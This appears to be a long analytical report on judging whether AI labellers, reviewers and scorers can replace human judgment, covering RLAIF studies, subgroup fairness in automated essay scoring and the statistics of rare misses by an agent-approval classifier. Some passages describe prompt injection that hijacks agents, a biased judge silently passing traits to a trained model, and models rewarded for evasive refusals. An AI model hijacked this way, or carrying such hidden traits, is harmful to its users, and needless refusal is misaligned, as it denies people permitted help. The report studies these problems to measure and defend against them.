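Meta's regular reports don't yet do this. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but precision normally means the share of removals that were correct. If Meta removed 300 million pieces out of 100 billion, and just under 100 million of those removals were wrong, it would meet the 0.1% figure even though nearly a third of its removals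 were mistakes. The figures cover late 2025, before the wider rollout, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for later reports.

Even that use may be difficult, because Meta is changing how it measures violations while also changing who removes them. The company estimates how common prohibited content is from labelled samples. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of content views in late 2025. Meta attributes the increase to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. Its next reports will also use AI to help with this measurement. If that AI misses the same kinds of posts as the AI used for moderation, Meta will underestimate how much prohibited content remains on the platform.

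The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms should use language models to moderate content. The Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, could ask the company to have people and AI label the same random sample for at least one reporting period and to publish both estimates. Readers could then tell whether a change in the estimates came from a change in what is on the platform or from the switch between human and AI labeling.

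## Do models trained on AI feedback turn out as well as those trained on human feedback?

When a model judge's verdicts are used to train another model, its mistakes can affect that model's behavior as well as the grades. Developers can test the trained model directly. It may turn out as good as one trained on human labels even if the AI and human labels often differ, or worse even if they mostly agree.

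### How preference labels train a chatbot

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers. People then pick the better of two answers to each of many prompts, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers normally assume that the chance of a person preferring the first answer depends only on the gap between the reward model's two scores, r₁ and r₂:

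P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r₁ − r₂)</sup>)

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a chatbot trained only to maximize the score can end up writing strange text that scores well.

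RLAIF changes only who picks the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 Large as the labeller. It wrote out its reasoning about the two answers, then gave each a probability. On 18% of pairs, it favoured the same position after the answers were swapped, so the researchers had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

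Many later studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. The comparison between human and AI labels works the same way.

### Labelling errors can fade or grow

Random labelling errors partly cancel out, but systematic ones don't. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a careless labeller flips 10% of the labels at random. The labels still favour A 74% of the time, so with enough of them the reward model will learn that A is better. But if a labeller agrees with people on 95% of pairs and picks the longer answer in the other 5%, the chatbot can learn to make all its answers longer.

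Even random labeling errors make the trained model worse when there are many of them. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a set of human preferences between summaries, then restored the human label for a fifth of the pairs. A model trained on this mixture beat reference summaries 65% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on the original labels. They then used the pairs that had both labels to estimate how far the flipped labels distorted the training objective, and subtracted that distortion. This raised the win rate to 79%.

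GPT-4o mini judged those summaries. Random flips also poorly mimic the errors of an AI labeller with consistent biases. In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues used a weak model as the labeller and a stronger one in place of people. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the correction recovered about 60% of the loss. Because the stronger model also judged the results, this experiment measures how well the method recovers that model's preferences, not people's.

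Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate labels lead to a better model. They trained two summarisers that differed only in the prompt they gave the AI labeller. The first prompt's labels agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and the second's on 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second summariser 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The researchers had expected this and suggest that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the final model, though they caution that comparing two models isn't conclusive. Reward model accuracy was a worse guide to summariser quality than label agreement, since it was higher for the first summariser (77.9%) than for the second (74.2%).

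These two summarisers won 63% and 67% of comparisons against the starting model. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the labeller with a much smaller one that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and the win rate against the starting model fell from 71% to 68%. The more accurate labels gave the better result both times, but a two-point gap in agreement changed the win rate about as much as a 15-point gap did. Some of this is probably noise, since the three-point fall was not statistically significant. Still, a developer could not have predicted the size of either difference from the agreement rates alone.

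### What Constitutional AI compared

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for chatbots at Anthropic. In the first phase, a model answers a harmful request, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. A new model is trained on the rewrites. In the second phase, a language model compares pairs of the new model's answers and picks the less harmful one in each pair, using one of 16 principles chosen at random.

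Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with AI ones only for harmlessness. Their reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers then talked to 24 versions of the models, choosing between two models' answers at a time. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the chatbots trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained only on human feedback, and Bai and colleagues concluded that AI labels had equalled or exceeded human feedback on harm.

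But the AI-feedback models began reinforcement learning after the phase of criticism and rewriting, while the human-feedback models began it as plain pre-trained models. That head start, rather than the AI labels, could explain some or all of the advantage.

The human labels also came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told evaluators to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They acknowledge that this change probably lowered the score of the chatbot trained on human harm labels. The workforce changed too, from Upwork and MTurk to Surge AI.

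The method is still useful because rewriting a few principles is much quicker than collecting a new set of human labels, which is one reason Bai and colleagues give for developing it. Their evidence shows that the whole procedure produced a better assistant, by the new standard, than the old human labels did. But it can't show how AI labels compare with labels from people who follow the same instructions. Lee and colleagues similarly note that Bai and colleagues "did not directly compare" human and AI feedback.

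Anthropic (2023) nevertheless told the public that the AI-feedback method was "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". This describes the scores fairly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI's labels were better than human labels.

### The direct comparison

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lee and colleagues at Google trained copies of a small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. For each task, one copy learned from existing human labels and the other from PaLM 2 Large's labels on the same dataset.

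Three human raters then judged each of about 2,000 instances, which contained one prompt and answers from several models. They ranked summaries and helpful replies from best to worst without ties, and marked each reply in the harmlessness task as harmful or harmless. Their rankings agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
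|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-label model preferred to human-label model** | 50% | 52% | Not measured |
| **The same, adjusted for length** | 47% | 50% | Not measured |
| **Replies rated harmless: AI labels / human labels** | Not measured | Not measured | 88% / 76% |
| **The same, adjusted for length** | Not measured | Not measured | 91% / 78% |
| **Reward model accuracy on human preferences: AI labels / human labels** | 74.2% / 79.3% | 67.8% / 76.0% | 69.7% / 72.1% |

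As with summaries, the dialogue reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels, but the chatbots trained with them were about as good at giving helpful replies and better at giving harmless ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the accuracy test favoured the human-label reward models, because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Those models could score well partly by learning the labellers' habits.

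The length adjustment estimates how often raters would have preferred each model if their answers had been equally long. It has little effect on the comparison between human and AI labels, but it shrinks both models' improvement over the starting model. For summaries, the AI-label model's win rate against the starting model falls from 71% to 59%, and the human-label model's falls from 73% to 61%. Much of the improvement from either kind of feedback therefore seems to come from writing longer answers.

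The 12-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant, but harmlessness needs to be measured alongside helpfulness, because a chatbot that refused every request would be 100% harmless. Lee and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the helpfulness results don't show whether the more harmless model was still useful.

The human baseline was also narrow. The dialogue labels came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies. Beating those labels doesn't show that PaLM 2 would beat carefully trained safety reviewers.

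The human-feedback model also depended partly on AI judgment. To choose the final version of each model, the researchers shortlisted four candidates, had a language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and looked at a dozen examples themselves. A developer who relied only on people might have chosen a different version.

### How close is "on par"?

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can perform "on-par" with human feedback. For summaries and helpful replies, their evidence is that the head-to-head win rates did not differ significantly from 50%. They set no margin for how close to 50% counts as a match, so the test can't establish one by itself.

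A confidence interval would help, but the paper gives only the total number of rating instances, not the number behind each win rate. If n comparisons are independent, the standard error of a 50% win rate is 0.5 / √n. The table shows the 90% intervals for several possible values of n.

| Comparisons | Interval around 50% | Interval around the length-adjusted 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.2% to 55.8% | 41.2% to 52.8% |
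| 500 | 46.3% to 53.7% | 43.3% to 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% to 52.6% | 44.4% to 49.6% |
| 2,000 | 48.2% to 51.8% | 45.2% to 48.8% |

If the margin is five points, the AI-label model must win at least 45% of comparisons. The unadjusted result for summaries passes with 500 comparisons but not with 200. The length-adjusted result needs about 1,700, nearly all the instances the study had for three tasks and several side experiments.

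One of the side experiments gives a rough idea of how many instances were rated. For that experiment, Lee and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the difference between win rates of 71% and 68%. If they treated these as two independent samples of equal size, each contained about 1,500 ratings, or 500 instances with three raters each. Because the win rates are rounded, the number of instances could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,200. If the head-to-head comparison was about as large, the two models' summaries probably match to within five points before the length adjustment, but it is unclear whether they do after it. The adjusted figure deserves less weight, because it depends on a statistical model of how length affects raters, and the summaries were almost equally long on average (164 and 161 characters).

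A tie also means little if the test would have produced one whatever the labels were. The two labelling prompts mostly resolve this concern for summaries, because evaluators noticed a difference between the summarisers trained on each prompt's labels. Lee and colleagues report no similar check for helpful replies.

Their comparison of the labels themselves is weaker. PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, which the researchers compared with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people. But they had kept only the pairs on which the human labeller strongly preferred one summary, while the human figure describes the dataset in general. People would probably also have agreed with each other more often on these easier cases. The AI labeller's best agreement was only 69% for helpful replies and 72% for harmless ones. *HRLAIF* (2024) found similar unevenness with a different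 labeller, which agreed with manual labels on 78% of open questions but had notable weaknesses on other kinds of prompt.

Two models with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed while reading the summaries that the human-label model sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-label model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small can't rule out a modest difference. An invented age is harmless in a summary of a relationship problem, but in a summary of a medical record it would be much worse than clumsy grammar.

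The researchers did not break down the results by type of user or subject, or test the finished models against new attempts to trick them. They urge "extreme caution" in fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they consider carefully trained human experts the gold standard. This warning is easy to overlook. Their conference slides extend the phrase "on par" to all three tasks, although AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmlessness, and the 2026 statistical review repeats that RLAIF "can match RLHF" on summaries and dialogue. Both statements are reasonable for these datasets, but neither supports replacing expert labellers elsewhere.

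### Later tests of the labels

Much other research on AI feedback compares it with no feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) shows how this comparison can exaggerate the value of AI feedback. Developers often trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback could raise win rates by more than ten points. But training the model to imitate GPT-4's answers from the start worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little or no gain.

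The feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this result to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Their finding means that a large improvement over a starting model is poor evidence that AI labels are as good as human ones. It doesn't undermine the head-to-head comparison by Lee and colleagues, because both of those models had the same starting point.

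Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, kept the pairs of answers the same and changed only the source of the labels. They trained a model with only 125 million parameters on some human-labelled pairs, then used it to label the rest. When GPT-4 compared chatbots trained on these labels with chatbots trained on the original human labels, those trained on the AI labels won close to 50% of the time for each of five models.

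Each of those win rates comes from only 100 prompts, so its 95% interval extends about ten points in either direction. No people judged the results, and the labeller was trained on human labels. The experiment is better evidence that a small model can add to a limited set of human labels than that developers can do without them. When GPT-4 supplied the labels without any training on the human ones, the resulting chatbot sometimes scored worse than the one trained on the small labeller's output.

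*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a similar test that added human judges and a control group trained on random labels. The AI labels came from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Four annotators compared 250 pairs of answers. With DPO, models trained on the probe's labels clearly beat those trained on random labels but trailed those trained on the original human labels. With identity preference optimisation (IPO), a different training method, they beat both.

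The reversal may partly reflect the small sample, and the researchers tested IPO on only one of their two models. But in their automated tests, too, DPO was the method most sensitive to wrong labels. A claim that AI labels are good enough should therefore name the training method, because the same labels may work as well as human ones under one method but not another.

### Equal labels or equal budgets?

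These studies mostly compare equal numbers of human and AI labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy more AI labels than human ones. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, $400 buys about 6,700 AI labels or 600 human ones, so AI labels could produce the better chatbot even if each one is less reliable.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. Synthetic data achieved high win rates with as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it for helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and did not match it for summaries at any budget they tested. This strongly supports using synthetic data when money is short, but it doesn't show that an AI label is as good as a human label, or that a developer who can afford both should give up the human ones.

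Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used source of human preferences performed substantially worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the data to the same domain. An AI labeller might therefore match human feedback from one source but not the other. Anyone who claims a match should identify the human dataset as carefully as the AI model.

AI labels are also likely to do worse where people's preferences are unfamiliar to the labeller. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns where to place advertisements in a chatbot's answers, strong general-purpose models prompted to act as judges did not reliably recover people's preferences. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was the worst judge at first, but after training on the human comparisons it did significantly better than the leading models. The human comparisons evidently contained information that the stronger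 models lacked. The study did not test chatbots trained on the judges' labels, but a chatbot can't learn a preference from labels that don't reflect it.

Human feedback is not always the better training signal, though. A reward model has to score answers unlike any that people labelled, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, report that reward models trained on human preferences handle unfamiliar inputs poorly. Strong model judges handle them better but cost more to run. Lee and colleagues found related evidence when they replaced the reward model with a language model that scored each new answer directly. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with the same small labeller 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment. Lee and colleagues did not compare this method directly with RLHF.

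The benefit of combining human and AI labels depends on how developers combine them. Lee and colleagues pooled both sets of labels for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead trained a program to predict which pairs of responses would benefit most from a human label and sent only those to people. The resulting mixture produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone. Prompts that raised moderate safety concerns were among those that benefited from human labels. These results are for reward models, and Razin and colleagues showed that a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot.

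### Traits that a quality test misses

A labeller can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote meaningless syllables or numbers, and a judge that had been made to favour a particular animal scored them. The model never saw any text from the judge, but training on the scores still shifted the model's own preference towards the judge's favourite animal, relative to a model whose judge favoured a different one.

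This can happen because the scores slightly favour outputs that are linked, inside the model being trained, to liking that animal. Reinforcing those outputs also strengthens the preference, although a person reading them would see only syllables or numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference labels alone, with a biased judge passing traits to a neutral model.

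A fondness for an animal is harmless, and neither experiment shows that a commercial labeller has passed on anything dangerous. Human labellers can also pass on their biases. But raters who compare two chatbots' summaries are unlikely to notice a change in what the chatbots say about unrelated subjects. Developers could look for such changes by training models on labels from several different AI judges and from people, then asking every model the same questions about subjects the training never covered.

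## Does the match hold for every group of people and kind of case?

An automated reviewer can agree with people on most cases and still do badly on one kind. Suppose a model judge and human moderators label the same 1,000 comments, 100 of them in a regional dialect.

| | Comments | Same verdict | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| Dialect | 100 | 70 | 70.0% |
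| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94.0% |

The overall rate looks good because only a tenth of the comments are in dialect. On a forum where half the comments were in dialect, the same judge would agree with people 83% of the time.

Moderators who don't speak the dialect may agree with each other no more than 70% of the time, so the judge isn't necessarily worse than people at reading it. Each group therefore needs its own human baseline.

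### Ways to divide the cases

A developer can divide the cases by who wrote the content or whom it affects. This would show whether an essay grader marks bilingual students too harshly, or whether a moderation system misses more insults against one religion than another.

Dividing the raters by group shows whether the machine agrees with some groups more than others. The developer keeps the cases the same and compares the machine's verdicts with women's ratings and then with men's, for example. The machine may treat every author alike and still reflect only one group's idea of what is offensive.

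Cases also vary in language, topic and difficulty. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) reports an average kappa of 0.755 across languages and countries in an international reading assessment. This is good evidence that multilingual scoring is feasible, but a country that wants to adopt it needs the figure for its own language. Results may not carry over even within one kind of task. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes agreement as specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

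### How many cases each group needs

If an automated judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 cases. A random sample would need about 7,000 cases to include 140 from a group that produces 2% of the content. Sampling each group separately requires fewer cases, and weighting the groups by their real shares then gives the overall rate. WestEd's *Machines imitating humans*, which gives advice on automated scoring of students' work, notes that such stratified sampling may be necessary.

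Comparing groups takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% agreement in one group and 85% in another, a developer needs about 680 cases from each.

Testing many groups produces false findings, just as trying many prompts does. Even if a judge works equally well for everyone, 14 independent tests at the 5% level have a 51% chance of showing at least one significant difference. Stricter thresholds reduce that risk but make real gaps harder to find.

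When a developer claims non-inferiority in every group, requiring all the groups to pass doesn't make a false claim more likely, because a single failure defeats the claim. But a good judge will often fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of seven groups, it will pass in all seven only 21% of the time. Raising the 21% to 80% requires about twice as many cases per group.

Developers should name the groups before they see the results. Otherwise they can hide a bad result by merging a small group into a larger one, and a critic can search through dozens of groups until one looks bad. An unexpected gap is still worth reporting, but it needs to be confirmed on new cases.

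### Written rules for grading essays

Testing organisations have had programs that grade essays for decades, and unlike most makers of model judges, they have written acceptance rules. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, published the best-known set in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the thresholds that testing programs have taken from it:

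- **Agreement with people:** quadratic weighted kappa between the machine and human raters should be at least 0.70. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.
- **Loss against human agreement:** that kappa should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- **Score difference:** the machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

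The threshold is 0.70 because, at that correlation, machine scores account for about half the variation in human scores (0.7² = 0.49). This is a convention and doesn't show that half is enough for any particular test. Williamson and colleagues also wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. A machine that replaces the human rater arguably needs to meet a higher standard, because nobody is there to correct it.

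The rules are still in use. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) cites the 0.70 threshold for essay scoring by language models. But researchers often leave out the other rules, and *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) notes a tendency to report only weighted kappa.

Casabianca and colleagues, who also work at ETS, criticise the measures themselves. Kappa depends partly on how reliable the human raters are, so they consider an alternative that tries to remove the raters' random errors. They define an essay's true score as the average it would receive from many human raters, then calculate

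PRMSE = 1 − (machine's mean squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving every essay the average score. On one test question, the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the score difference was 0.01, so the machine easily met those two thresholds, but its PRMSE was only 0.25. The drawback of PRMSE is that at least some essays need ratings from more than one person.

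An engine can meet all these thresholds overall and still be unfair to a group, so Williamson and colleagues also ask for evidence of the consequences for subgroups. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) uses three newer measures of such unfairness. Overall score accuracy shows whether the machine makes larger errors for some groups, and overall score difference shows whether it consistently scores a group higher or lower than human raters do. Conditional score difference shows whether students of equal ability get different machine scores depending on their group.

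These measures can give different results. An engine that pulls every score towards the middle will give a low-scoring group higher marks than human scorers do, even if it treats students of equal ability alike. *Research & Expertise*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, summarises a study by the company that applied all three measures to GPT-4o, a fine-tuned model and an older kind of scoring engine. None of these systems was entirely free of subgroup effects.

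### Seven groups of students in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports a large subgroup check. Students wrote 9.7 million answers to 24 questions in the state's reading and language arts tests. An automated engine alone scored about 72% of them, and people determined the final score for the rest, including a random sample of about 10% that human readers scored without seeing the engine's marks.

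The agency's contractor applied the 2012 thresholds, plus a limit on the loss of exact agreement, to all students together and, unchanged, to seven groups: girls, boys, and Black, Latino, White, economically disadvantaged and emergent bilingual students (those still learning English). Every group had at least 3,682 scored answers to each question.

One short-answer question failed the limit on exact agreement for boys and for emergent bilingual students. All other results, for every group, were within the limits. The question that failed was probably a tenth-grade one, the only short-answer question on which the engine matched human scores less often than two readers matched each other. Across all students, the gap on that tenth-grade question was 4.6 points, just inside the limit of 5.25.

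Using the same score-difference limit for every group is lenient, because the engine could score one group 0.15 standard deviations too high and another 0.15 too low and still pass, leaving a gap of 0.30 between them. The actual average differences between groups were no more than 0.04 on any type of question, which is much stronger evidence of equal treatment than staying within the limit alone.

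However, the contractor had used part of the random sample to retrain the engine, including roughly one in seven of the essays, judging by the size of the validation set. This may have raised the agreement figures slightly.

The comparison also leaves out answers that the engine rejected under fixed rules. It gave a zero, with no human check, to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the test materials, and answers written mainly in Spanish. Rules like these covered about 16% of third-grade essays. Human readers also reject answers that are too short or in the wrong language, so most of these zeros may be correct. But the reassuring figures for emergent bilingual students don't measure whether the engine wrongly rejected more of their answers than other students'. To find out, the agency would need people to read a random sample of the rejected answers from each group.

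Texas also divided the answers by difficulty. The engine estimates how likely each of its scores is to match an expert's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to people. The agency found that the engine did not perform well on these answers, which supports sending them to people.

### When groups of raters disagree

Essay graders share a scoring guide, but people who judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe may disagree about what "safe" should mean. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group of US raters judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, every conversation had ratings from the same 104 people, while most such datasets have three to five raters per conversation.

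How much raters agreed with others in their own racial or ethnic group varied by group. On a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than raters in other groups did. On two other measures, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. An automated judge could therefore match the level of human agreement in one group but fall short of it in another, and the group where it fell short could depend on the measure used. These figures don't show which group considered more of the conversations unsafe.

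The difference between experts and ordinary raters was larger. The safety experts' label differed from the majority verdict of the other raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A judge that copied the experts perfectly would agree with the majority only 66% of the time. The experts may recognise harms that other people miss, or they may be stricter than users want. A developer has to decide whose standard the judge should follow before counting either agreement rate as a success.

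Small groups are also a problem here. A few unusual people among the 13 multiracial raters could change that group's result, even though the group produced 4,550 overall verdicts. The number of people matters more than the number of ratings when measuring what a group thinks.

### Can a model predict a group's opinion better than its members can?

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can estimate a group's average opinion better than asking a few of the group's members can. This challenges a common assumption among developers that asking a few members is the best way to represent a group.

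Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of that figure, because it can only be 100% or 0%. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Averaging the answers of five randomly chosen women reduces this to 0.042. A model whose estimate is off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, so it does about as well as the five women.

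Amin and colleagues express the general point with a formula. If k people or models each estimate the group's average opinion, the expected squared error of their combined estimate is

b² + cV + (1 − c)V / k

Here b is their average bias, V is how much their individual estimates vary, and c is how strongly their errors correlate. Adding more estimates reduces only the last term. A model's estimates vary little, so one model estimate can be more accurate than one person's even if the model is somewhat biased. This advantage shrinks as more people are added.

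The researchers tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 crowdworkers from each gender group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the target was the percentage of each group who said yes. Other people and the models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call the comment toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

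This is a good argument against treating a handful of human labels as the truth. But a model can match five people and still be wrong by 20 points, as in the invented example. The result also depends on the model, since some did worse than people.

The models' accuracy also fell for some narrower groups. Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on the DICES conversations, and every model's error grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups. Part of this may be because narrow groups have few raters in DICES, which makes their average ratings uncertain. That can't be the whole explanation, because several models did better on Gen Z men without education beyond high school than on Gen Z as a whole. DICES contains no human estimates of other people's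 views, so this test can't show whether people would have done better.

A model can also have low error by giving nearly the same answer for every group. To check for this, the researchers measured how well estimators could predict which comments one group found more toxic than another did. When people estimated ratings for their own groups, the predicted differences between men and non-binary people had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences. For three of the models, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08. The p-values for these comparisons were between 0.02 and 0.03, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing 19 models, so the human advantage is plausible but not firmly established. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people.

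Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates less accurate. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but 89% did. The model had considered who the insult was about instead of how people would react to it.

Amin and colleagues limit their conclusion to average opinions about toxicity and chatbot safety. An average of 50% doesn't show why a group is divided, and some decisions may call for members of the group to take part even if a model can predict their views. The researchers also recommend testing models separately for each group and having people audit them periodically. A developer who follows this advice still has to collect many direct ratings from each group, so the savings come mainly from later cases.

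## How can rare, serious misses be measured before and after the switch?

Random samples of ordinary traffic contain very few serious misses, because a miss occurs only when an agent attempts something dangerous and the reviewer lets it through. Suppose one action in 2,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 10% of those. There is then one serious miss per 20,000 actions on average. Experts who checked 10,000 random actions would see only about five dangerous ones and would have a 61% chance of finding no misses. But if the agent took a million actions a day, the reviewer would miss about 50 dangerous ones each day.

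### What a clean record can prove

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record this lucky only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A reviewer that catches all 100 planted cases could still have a miss rate of about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss, or about 4,700 if the reviewer misses one.

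Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody observed in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If nobody checks the actions a reviewer approves, the reviewer's record will show no misses, however many there were.

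The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work when a test finds no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's method, which also works when failures are few.

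### Nine misses in 52 cases

Anthropic's approval classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, or about nine. For an observed rate r in n cases, Wilson's 95% interval is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The classifier missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). In the later test with planted commands, it missed 11%, which is within that range. The two results don't show whether the classifier had improved or the planted commands were easier to catch.

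The classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 cases. That isn't a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would hardly narrow the interval, because rerunning the same cases doesn't add new ones.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Repeated runs matter much more for another of Anthropic's figures. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its agent with automated approval. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios, and if all the runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

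The truth is probably somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the loss of information. If each scenario has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, then

effective number of attempts = total attempts / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The correlation can't be estimated from 720 identical results, but other tests suggest plausible values. Miller's standard errors for 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, imply a correlation of about 0.28. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked model judges for repeated verdicts on the same cases and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between their errors on one benchmark.

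| Correlation between runs | Effective attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.28 | 203 | 1.5% |
| 0.66 | 104 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

The 0.4% bound applies to how often these 72 attacks would work if repeated. For new attacks of the same kind, the bound is nearer 4%. Neither bound isolates the classifier's effect, because the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

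### Where to find dangerous cases

Ordinary traffic contains so few dangerous actions that developers have to look for them elsewhere. Where they look can change the measured miss rate more than chance does. Tests of Anthropic's approval classifier have produced very different miss rates.

| Cases | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Not given | 7% |
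| Planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | 17% |
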